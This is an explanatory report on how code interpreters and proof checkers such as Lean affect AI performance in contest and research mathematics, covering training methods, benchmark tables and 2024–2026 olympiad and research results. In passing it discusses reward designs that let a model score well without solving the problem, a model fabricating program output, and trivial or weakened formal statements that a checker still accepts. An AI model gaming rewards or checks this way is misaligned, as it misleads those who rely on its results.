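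The training also helped on other puzzles. On Knights and Knaves, which involves working out who is lying, Qwen3-8B reached 93.1%, compared with 77.1% when rewarded only for answers. On AR-LSAT it reached 73.9%, compared with 67.3%.

For zebra puzzles, giving a model a solver still works better than having it learn from one. Qwen3-4B solved 84.9% of ZebraLogic with Skaisgiris and colleagues' exact-cover solver and no extra training, 11 points more than SPRING achieved by training the thinking version. A solver-trained model has the advantage when no solver is available, or when a problem mixes deduction with reading that nobody has worked out how to formalise.

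## Does calling code while thinking raise scores in competition mathematics?

Calling code while thinking raises scores in competition mathematics, but usually only after a model has been trained to do it. In the clearest recent test, the same trained model scored 8 to 18 points higher on contest questions when it could run Python. Models given Python without such training tend to ignore it or do slightly worse. On the easier contests, strong models with code now score close to 100%, which leaves little room for further gains.

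SPRING used a solver only during training, while the systems in this section train with a Python interpreter and still use it afterwards. Most of the results come from AIME (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination), a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers. Researchers have a model attempt each problem 8 to 32 times and report the average. This reduces the noise from the model's randomness but not the uncertainty from having so few problems, and 95% confidence intervals for one year's AIME are often 10 points or more either way.

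### Reinforcement learning with an interpreter

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate solutions that already contain code and its output. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made such solutions for *ReTool* by replacing the manual calculations in long chains of thought with code. They kept only the solutions that still reached the right answer.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems by tool-integrated reasoning, running code as it reasons. At the end of each attempt, or rollout, a program compares the final answer with the answer key. In ReTool the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The reward depends on nothing else, not even whether the code ran, because extra rewards give a model more ways to score well without solving the problem.

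Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, compares several attempts at the same problem. If an attempt earns reward r, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

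The choice of training problems strongly affects how much a model gains from learning to use code. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the training signal has an upper bound proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem, so it can be strongest when the model succeeds about half the time. Training a model to use Python on a single reasoning task raised its score by 27.4 points, but training on 107 varied tasks at once raised the average by only 3.3, partly because many problems were far too hard. Starting with the problems that had the most room for improvement increased the average gain to 9.3 points.

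The interpreter's output needs special treatment. It appears in the same text as the model's tokens, but the model did not write it, and training on it would teach the model to predict what Python prints. The software therefore masks it. Each token k gets a weight mₖ, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the interpreter did, and the update to the network is proportional to

Σₖ mₖ · A · ∇ log π(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁)

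Here π is the probability the model assigns to token xₖ given all the text before it, including any Python output. The model thus learns to respond to that output but not to generate it.

Masking the output seems to help modestly. When Bai and colleagues switched it off, their model's score fell from 42.3% to 39.7% on AIME 2024 and from 86.4% to 84.0% on a 500-question sample of MATH. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) found no significant difference in the imitation stage and left the output unmasked there.

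### ReTool and its text-only baseline

Feng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without long chains of thought, and measured what each stage of training added.

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no code | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Imitation of solutions with code, no reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning in text only | 40.0% | 36.7% |
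| Imitation and reinforcement learning with Python | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The code interpreter added 27 points on AIME 2024 and about 13 on AIME 2025. Training with it took 400 steps, while the text-only version took 1,080 to reach its 40.0%. During reinforcement learning, the average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, the average amount of code grew nearly fivefold, and code appeared earlier in the response.

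The gain seems to vanish when the starting model already reasons at length. Feng and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, which then scored 72.5% and 54.3% with Python. *AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists that model at 72.9% and 59.0% without any tools. The test conditions differed, and ReTool's training limited responses to about 16,000 tokens, which may have handicapped a model that normally writes more. Still, the 27-point gain is better evidence about a model with weak written reasoning than about reasoning models in general.

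### Capability limits and the length of reasoning

A higher average score can mean that a model solves new problems, or that it solves the same problems more often. Bai and colleagues separated the two with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has chance p of solving a problem, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. As the number of attempts k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving.

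Qwen2.5-Math-7B had clearly higher pass@k on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when it used code than when it worked in text. The original model, with a prompt inviting it to write code, had the best result at large k, where it eventually matched or overtook the version trained with reinforcement learning. Running Python seems to let the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, whereas reinforcement learning mainly makes it solve problems more reliably.

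The comparison between the original model's text and code attempts is more reliable than the one between the trained models. For the trained models, Bai and colleagues first described the text condition as the code-trained model with its interpreter removed, but in the published version they described it as a model trained in text. If the earlier description is right, that condition understates what text-only training can do, because the model had learned to depend on Python.

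Bai and colleagues' trained model averaged 34.4% accuracy with 1,726 tokens per response across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the olympiad-level OlymMATH. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 44.7% with 13,831 tokens. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode got 33.0% with 9,705, but Bai and colleagues capped it at 10,000 tokens, which probably cut off most of its responses. Luo and colleagues report 76.0% for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on AIME 2024, compared with 44.6% under the cap. Code made the reasoning much shorter, but the apparent tie in accuracy with Qwen3-8B comes from the cap.

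Running code successfully did not guarantee a right answer. In 36.0% of the wrong responses, every piece of code ran without an error. In 34.5% of the right responses, the last piece of code failed, so the model must have got the answer from earlier output or its own reasoning.

### AgentMath: the same examples with and without code

Luo and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by training Qwen3-8B on two versions of the same 20,000 examples, one in text and one with code.

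| Stage of training | Text, AIME 2024 | Code, AIME 2024 | Text, AIME 2025 | Code, AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After imitation | 57.1% | 60.5% | 49.2% | 53.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 68.7% | 76.2% | 57.5% | 67.5% |

The code interpreter raised scores by 3 to 4 points after imitation learning and by 8 to 10 points after reinforcement learning. It also cut training from about 1,600 steps to 400 and shortened responses by about 14%, a much smaller reduction than in the comparisons by Bai and colleagues.

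The quality and quantity of the training examples mattered more than the interpreter. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V3, made the examples by rewriting existing chains of thought, replacing heavy calculations with code and predicting the code's output. With these raw examples, the model scored only 35.3% on AIME 2024. Correcting the format, discarding code that failed, substituting Python's real output and adding examples of error repair, among other steps, raised the score to 60.5%. Using 300,000 examples instead of 20,000 raised it to 78.4%, still without reinforcement learning.

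The reward in AgentMath pays for calling code. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer with n code runs earns

1 + min(1, 0.1 + 0.01n)

if n is at least 1, and just 1 if the model ran no code. Ten runs thus earn 1.2 and thirty earn 1.4. Luo and colleagues describe the bonus as an incentive for efficiency, but it rises with every extra run up to the ninetieth. During training, the share of responses with code went from 70% to 95% and the average number of runs from 27 to 31. These increases are poor evidence that the model found code useful, since the reward would have encouraged them anyway.

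At larger sizes, AgentMath's lead over reasoning models that use only text disappears.

| Size | Qwen3 reasoning model, text only, AIME 2025 | AgentMath with Python, AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| 30 billion | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| 235 billion | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The two columns differ in training as well as in tools, so the gains cannot be credited to tools alone. Luo and colleagues also lacked the resources to train the largest AgentMath with reinforcement learning, which might have let it overtake the text-only model.

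### What happens when a reasoning model is simply offered Python

Cheng and colleagues simply told reasoning models that Python was available, then tested them on BeyondAIME, a harder set of AIME-style problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score fell from 54.3% to 50.3%, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking's from 66.0% to 58.0%. The models rarely called the interpreter, averaging 0.07 calls per response for the smaller one and 0.00 for the larger, so bad code cannot explain the drops. The changed prompt alone seems to have made their reasoning worse. Hwang and colleagues found smaller drops in two other Qwen3 comparisons, about 2 points averaged over five contests.

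Cheng and colleagues designed their training method, Trice, to teach a model to use code without damaging its ability to reason in text. For the imitation stage, they had the teacher model GPT-OSS-120B attempt each problem with and without Python, and kept the "tool-advantaged" problems, where Python made it substantially more accurate. A 4-billion-parameter model that imitated solutions to these problems scored 75.0% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), compared with 69.6% when it imitated solutions to randomly selected problems.

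Training the model to imitate only solutions with code weakened its reasoning in text. Its score on BeyondAIME without Python fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its responses ran out of tokens. One problem asked for the smallest positive integer that is not a sum of exactly 7,263 terms of the form ±2ᵇ, and then for its remainder when divided by 29. With no interpreter available, the model still wrote a program for sums of four terms and made up the output, which wrongly excluded 31 (16 + 16 − 2 + 1 = 31). The model inferred a false pattern from this result and eventually repeated almost the same line more than 1,500 times until it hit the token limit. Mixing text-only solutions into the training examples brought the score without Python back up to 49.0%.

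The length of the imitation stage also affected whether reinforcement learning was stable. Cheng and colleagues tried 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples with the 30-billion-parameter model, and only 8 led to stable training. After one pass, the model called code often but badly, and reinforcement learning made this worse. After 16 passes, it was more accurate than after 8 but had begun to copy the teacher's quirks, and reinforcement learning still collapsed.

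The reinforcement learning used 4,325 olympiad-level problems and rewarded only correct answers. Cheng and colleagues then tested the same trained models with and without Python, allowing up to 80,000 tokens per response.

| Test | Trice-4B without Python | Trice-4B with Python | Trice-30B without Python | Trice-30B with Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 96.7% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
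| HMMT 2025 | 71.3% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 92.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 58.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad questions with short answers) | 61.0% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| APEX 2025 (very hard olympiad problems) | 5.6% | 13.9% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

These gains of 8 to 18 points come from tool use alone, since nothing else changed. The APEX row is much weaker evidence than the others. Every score in it is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that each model gave only 36 graded answers, so the 16.7-point gain would amount to six more correct answers.

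### Code-critical problems

The gain is largest on problems that need a search too long to write out in words. Cheng and colleagues call such searches "code-critical" and report that Trice with Python solved these problems when much larger text-only models could not.

In the problem about signed powers of two, code can help even though a full search is impossible. No program can try every sum of 7,263 terms, but a short one can handle small cases. The smallest unreachable number is 3 with one term, 11 with two, 43 with three and 171 with four. Each is four times the one before, minus 1. If that continues, the number for 7,263 terms is (2 · 4⁷²⁶³ + 1)/3, which leaves a remainder of 23, the official answer. The pattern is not a proof, but these contests mark only the final answer, so a correct guess gets the same credit as a full argument. Part of the gain from tools on AIME-type tests may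 come from such guesses.

Such exploration appears to be common. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label the purpose of the code in problems that Trice-30B solved. Finding patterns in small cases and searching through possibilities came up more often than plain calculation. These labels are only a rough guide because they come from another language model, but they fit Bai and colleagues' results on AIME 2024 and OlymMATH. Split by topic, those results showed that code helped a lot in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but hardly at all in geometry, where the difficulty is usually in setting up the right picture.

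### Reasoning in code alone

Most systems alternate between prose and code. Hwang and colleagues argue that this underuses the interpreter, because a model often works out the answer in prose and runs code only to confirm it. The model may also make an arithmetic error in prose and copy the wrong number into its program. Their method, THINC, allows one short plan in prose and then only code, with each program building on the output of the earlier ones.

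A 4-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate 12,200 examples from Qwen3.5-27B, all correct solutions with at least three pieces of working code and a plan that took up less than half the tokens. It then averaged 48.1% on five contest sets, down from the 65.0% it had scored in text before training. Reinforcement learning raised its average to 78.1%. Its final answer came from the interpreter's output in 99.2% of cases.

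The best evidence for THINC's format is a comparison with ASTER-4B, which has the same starting model and similar training but alternates prose with code. ASTER-4B averaged 73.8% and used slightly more tokens than THINC, with 11.1 code runs per problem compared with THINC's 6.1. The 95% confidence intervals, about ±4 to 5 points, overlap, though THINC scored higher on all five sets. THINC also scored 86.0% on AIME 2026, compared with 76.7% for the starting model, which dates from July 2025 and so cannot have seen the problems in training.

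Hwang and colleagues also report that their small model beat Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a text-only model almost 60 times its size, by 78.1% to 75.2%. This depends on their limit of 32,000 tokens per response. Cheng and colleagues tested the same 4-billion-parameter starting model in text with a limit of 80,000:

| Test | Starting model in text, 32,000 tokens | Starting model in text, 80,000 tokens | THINC-4B, 32,000 tokens |
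| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 73.1% | 82.5% | 85.8% |
| HMMT 2025 | 50.2% | 68.8% | 74.0% |
| BeyondAIME | 45.8% | 54.3% | 56.1% |

When allowed to write more, the text-only model makes up most of the difference. Qwen3-235B-Thinking also improves, from 68.8% to 88.8% on HMMT, although the two groups may have used different releases of it. As with long multiplication, a model can often replace the solver by writing more. Code reaches a similar score with far fewer tokens, which matters a great deal for cost. But testing with a tight token limit makes the gain from tools look larger than it would be for a user willing to wait.

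### Nine areas beyond contests

Code suits contest problems because they have short, exact answers and often allow a search. In *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the same models with and without code on ReasonZoo, a benchmark covering nine areas. The table gives the results for Qwen3-235B, which answered in text, by writing a single program, or by calling Python over several rounds.

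| Area | No code | One program | Several rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number calculation | 44.5% | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| Primary-school contest problems | 31.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| Puzzles such as Sudoku | 38.1% | 60.7% | 70.4% |
| Error-correcting codes | 75.7% | 78.8% | 79.1% |
| Boolean logic | 54.8% | 69.0% | 71.6% |
| Everyday logic, including zebra puzzles | 53.3% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| Operations research | 45.0% | 52.0% | 58.0% |
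| Physics | 40.0% | 23.0% | 31.0% |
| Formal languages | 29.8% | 39.6% | 60.2% |
| Average | 45.8% | 52.8% | 61.0% |

The gains are largest, at 24 to 32 points, on puzzles, formal languages and everyday logic, where a program can search or apply rules mechanically. Using several rounds of code scores higher than using one program in every area, presumably because the model can react to the first program's output.

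Physics is the exception, for this model and three others. With several rounds of code, Qwen3-8B fell from 22% to 18%, Qwen3-32B from 27% to 17% and DeepSeek-R1 from 41% to 17%. All four models did even worse with a single program. The physics scores are all whole percentages, so there were probably about 100 questions. Any one drop could be partly chance, but chance does not explain a drop in all eight comparisons. The questions are about mechanics, such as collisions and projectiles, and the hard part is probably choosing the right equations. Python cannot help with that choice, and writing a program early may cut short the reasoning that would. Tools built for physics may do better than a Python interpreter alone.

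With several rounds of code, the average gain grew with model size, from 3.4 points for Qwen3-8B to 4.9 for Qwen3-32B and 15.2 for Qwen3-235B. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from code. However, Qwen3-235B did surprisingly badly without code, which left it more room to improve. It scored 54.8% on Boolean logic, compared with 75.8% for Qwen3-32B, and also scored lower than the smaller model on number calculation and everyday logic. Even with code, its Boolean logic score stayed below the 75.8% that Qwen3-32B reached without it.

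Code did not save tokens here either. Qwen3-235B used an average of 9,586 tokens per correct answer with Python and 7,708 without. When responses were limited to fewer than about 8,000 tokens, models with code did slightly worse than those without, because calling the interpreter also uses tokens.

### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

On AIME, the gain in points shrinks as the unaided score rises. Luo and colleagues list scores with and without tools for the two OpenAI models below, both from April 2025. The last column gives the share of each model's mistakes that the tools removed.

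| Model | AIME 2025 without tools | AIME 2025 with tools | Tool gain | Mistakes removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trice-4B | 79.2% | 96.7% | 17.5 | 84% |
| o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% | 9.5 | 86% |
| Trice-30B | 89.2% | 99.2% | 10.0 | 93% |
| o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 | 93% |

The gain from tools falls from 17.5 points to 6.8, but the share of mistakes they remove does not fall. The gain shrinks because there are fewer mistakes left to remove. At 99.5%, o4-mini misses about one problem in 200, so no solver can add more than half a point. The pattern is less consistent on AIME 2024, where tools removed only 43% of o3's mistakes and 80% of o4-mini's.

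The gain holds up better on harder tests, where scores still have room to rise. On BeyondAIME, Python added 12.8 points to Trice-4B and 11.5 to Trice-30B, and on IMOAnswerBench it added about 8 to both. Trice-30B makes fewer mistakes without Python, so these gains removed a larger share of them than for Trice-4B, 40% against 31% on BeyondAIME and 29% against 20% on IMOAnswerBench. The larger model may be better at writing code, or a larger share of its mistakes may be ones that code can fix. Most mistakes on both tests remained with Python, which suggests that they come from planning rather than calculation.

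OpenAI has released far stronger models since o3 and o4-mini, and their AIME scores are now too close to the maximum to show whether Python helps them. Measuring its effect requires a harder test, such as FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, and two runs of the same model that differ only in access to Python. Both runs also need a generous token limit. Otherwise the score without Python reflects the limit as much as the model's ability, as it did for the small Qwen3 model that gained almost 19 points on HMMT from a higher token limit alone.

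## What does a proof checker add in olympiad and research mathematics?

A proof checker makes it almost certain that a proof is correct, and some systems also use it to guide their search for one. It is less clear how much it helps them find proofs. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language did as well as a system that wrote them in Lean. In the best-documented research result of 2026, Lean was used only after the search had ended.

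Contests such as AIME grade only the final answer, which a Python search can often find. The IMO and mathematical journals require a proof, so a correct guess is worth little there.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker takes a complete proof as input and reports whether it is correct. If a step is wrong, the error message shows where the proof breaks, but the model still has to find a better step. A calculator, by contrast, gives its user a result they did not have, as when Python returns 40 for 48 / 1.2.

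Most of the systems in this section use Lean together with Mathlib, a large community library of definitions and proved theorems. In Lean, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" can look like this:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The top line is the statement. The line `intro h` assumes "P and Q" and names this assumption h. Lean then displays the proof state, which lists what the proof may use (h) and what it still has to show (Q and P). The last line supplies the second half of h, then the first half. If the halves were in the opposite order, Lean would reject the line because it would have P where Q is required.

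*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains why Lean's verdict is reliable. Lines such as `intro h` are tactics, small programs that move a proof forward. Some tactics work out routine steps, such as combining several inequalities, so Lean does a little calculation as well as checking. The verdict does not depend on the tactics being free of bugs, because Lean turns the whole proof into one formal object, and a core program called the kernel checks that object.

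A model can find a proof in words and have Lean confirm it afterwards. It can also submit one tactic at a time and use each new proof state to decide what to try next.

### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, uses a rule engine instead of Lean. The engine supplies steps as well as guaranteeing them. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe a loop:

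1. The engine applies its rules to the given facts until it reaches the goal or can derive nothing new.
2. If it gets stuck, a language model proposes an auxiliary construction, meaning a point that the problem does not mention.
3. The engine adds the new point to its facts and resumes.

Suppose the task is to show that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. The engine cannot find a proof, so the model proposes adding D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD are then congruent because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share the side AD, so the angles at B and C are equal. The engine could not have added D itself because its rules only relate existing points. Trying every possible point would not work either, because there are infinitely many.

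The engine also produced the model's training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of geometric facts, let the engine deduce what it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it needed. When a proof used a point that did not appear in the conclusion, that point became an example of a useful auxiliary construction. This gave 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9% of which used such constructions.

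The test set was 30 IMO geometry problems set since 2000.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique and the previous best | 10 |
| Rule engine alone | 14 |
| Rule engine with GPT-4 proposing constructions | 15 |
| Rule engine with human-written rules for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

GPT-4 solves 15 more of the 30 problems with the engine than without it, a gain of 50 percentage points, but the engine solves 14 without any model, so GPT-4 contributed little. AlphaGeometry's own model added 11 problems to the engine's 14.

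The 30 problems were the ones that AlphaGeometry's notation could express, about three-quarters of the candidates. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and AlphaGeometry2 solved 84%. The new version has a broader notation, a stronger language model and an engine about a hundred times faster.

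Even proposing points may not need a neural network. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a program that draws the figure with numerical coordinates and looks for promising points, such as places where several curves meet, and also adds some points at random. The human-written rules in Trinh and colleagues' comparison were fixed in advance and did not take the figure into account, which probably explains why they solved only 18 problems.

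### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works on algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and it uses Lean at every step. Hubert and colleagues trained it in a loop of formalisation, search and learning.

A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, usually in several ways, which gave about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this does little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a formal statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.

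The search uses a network with 3 billion parameters that reads the current proof state, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean runs the tactics, the software discards the invalid ones, and the search continues from the most promising new states. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several smaller goals that all need proofs, the score counts only the longest branch, which favors splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

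The software discards failed attempts and trains the network on the proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted, so no answer key is needed.

On a hard problem, AlphaProof can run the same loop on that problem alone. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and the network trains on them. Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry. AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of computation per problem on one of Google's AI chips, 43.7% with 12 hours, and 58.3% when it could train on variants for the equivalent of 500 chip-days per problem. With variant training, it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

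### Olympiad results from 2024 to 2026

IMO contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved.

AlphaProof also had help from experts, who translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro used Python to generate 500 guesses, and AlphaProof tried for ten minutes to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong guesses on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on the hardest. A proof checker is useful here because it can check 500 attempted refutations, which no human grader would read.

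By 2025, language models no longer needed the checker to reach this level. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limits. Formal systems had improved too. *When AI Learned to Prove* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle proved five of the six problems in Lean.

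| Year | System | Language of the proofs | Result | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Lean and a geometry notation | 28 of 42 points | The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, by IMO rules |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | Ordinary language | 35 of 42 points | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | Ordinary language | 35 of 42 points | Three former IMO medallists |
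| 2025 | Harmonic's Aristotle | Lean | 5 of 6 problems | Lean |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | Probably ordinary language | 42 of 42 points | IMO organisers |

The Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei both announced perfect scores in July 2026. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

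Systems that use a proof checker have no comparable official result for 2026. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported on LinkedIn that four more systems had scored 42. One came from Axiom Math, a company known for computer-checked proofs, and the others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot. This is weaker evidence than the RedNote score because Das, not the IMO, ran the test.

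Three years of results suggest that a proof checker is not necessary for finding olympiad proofs. It does save people from grading proofs by hand. Six problems are easy to grade, so this saves little work at an olympiad, but it saves much more on a research proof that runs to thousands of pages.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Computer-checked proofs of several famous problems appeared in the second half of 2026. The proof checker played a different part in each.

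The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a different model from the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The agents could run code during the search, so some may have tried fragments in Lean, but OpenAI mentions Lean only for the last stage. On this account, the checker confirmed the result and did not guide the search.

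**Unique Games.** The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. OpenAI released a proof with a Lean version on 6 October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The proof was part of a large batch, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company published Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them. The model must therefore have found at least some of the proofs before their Lean versions existed, probably including the one for Unique Games.

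Andrew Wiles published a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, so Anthropic's project added a machine check but no new mathematics. Dozens of Claude agents completed the check in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Lean shaped this work throughout, because the goal was a proof that Lean would accept. Lean also helped the agents work together. In early attempts, they lost track of each other's work. The project recovered when they moved to a platform with a shared map of formal statements, which showed what to prove next. Once Lean had accepted a theorem, any agent could build on it without rereading its proof.

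The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average distribution. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof came as Lean code without a formal paper, and that Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages.

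How far Lean guided this search is uncertain. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the work from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. Lean plays no part in that account. But Anthropic writes, in its account of the Fermat project, that agents formalise many of its new results while still working on the proofs. Claude appears to use the partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it runs numerical experiments. The Riemann proof was probably developed that way, since it has 17 million lines of Lean and no paper.

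An earlier result on the zeta function, from August, followed a different order. Claude found the result, then two mathematicians reviewed it while Anthropic prepared a Lean version.

The clearest case of a checker guiding research is AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent from May 2026. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes how a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean verifies each step. The agent solved nine of the 353 open problems it tried from Paul Erdős's collection (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences (9%). Martin Cid Magazine reports that the successes cluster in areas where Mathlib is already extensive, so the checker's help depends on how much mathematics people have already formalised.

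### What the research proofs can and cannot show

These proofs show that language models with a proof checker can reach the frontier of mathematics. They do not show how much the checker contributed, because nobody has published a run of the same agents on the same problems without it. A fair test would give both versions the same number of tokens and count the correct proofs, with human referees checking the version without Lean. That refereeing would be expensive, and it is the work that Lean removes. Reviewers took two months to find a serious gap in Wiles's first version of the Fermat proof, and Wiles took another year to repair it.

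The work saved in checking is easier to see. On the day the Riemann proof was announced, Sutherland compiled all 175,187 of its files without error and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). An independently written checker checked the complete proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, declared full confidence in the result.

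A proof that passes Lean can still be hard to understand. Before the OpenAI announcement, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had a related proof about fluids that passed Lean, but its English explanation was barely readable, according to Scientific American. Sutherland, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), likewise expects that mathematicians will need to do much work to understand the details of the Riemann proof.

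A Lean proof does not show that a theorem is new, either. Another AI company announced that its model had solved ten Erdős problems, and mathematicians pointed out that the solutions were already in the literature. Lean proofs would not have prevented this mistake, because a proof of a known result is also valid.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so a mistranslation of the problem can go undetected, as the missing booking fee did in the ticket problem.

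A mistake in a formal statement is likely to be noticed if it makes the statement false, because no proof will pass and a system may even disprove it. The dangerous mistakes make the statement easier than the original. Hubert and colleagues found examples in miniF2F, a widely used set of formal competition problems, where some statements had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of such a statement even if it used none of the intended mathematics.

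When a problem asks for an answer, a proof checker can accept one that doesn't solve it. Suppose the task is to find all whole numbers with some property, and the system has to fill in the answer before proving it. If it fills in "all whole numbers with this property", the theorem is true and the proof is trivial, so someone has to look at the answer and reject it.

On the published evidence, automatic translation into formal language is not yet a safe way around the problem. The system that wrote AlphaProof's training problems correctly translated 60% of 50 representative IMO problems on its first try, but only 33% of those in combinatorics. That system dates from 2024, and current models are surely better. Human experts also spent the first day of the 2024 contest trying without success to formalise one of the combinatorics problems.

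For famous theorems, the best protection is a statement that other people wrote earlier. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They published it more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Roughly, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

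The zeta function is zero at −2, −4 and −6, so the statement would be false without that exception. An extra condition could be worse. If the statement covered only values of s with an imaginary part between −10 and 10, it would be true and fairly easy to prove, because the nearest of the other zeros have imaginary parts of about ±14.1. Lean would accept the proof, but the Riemann hypothesis would still be open.

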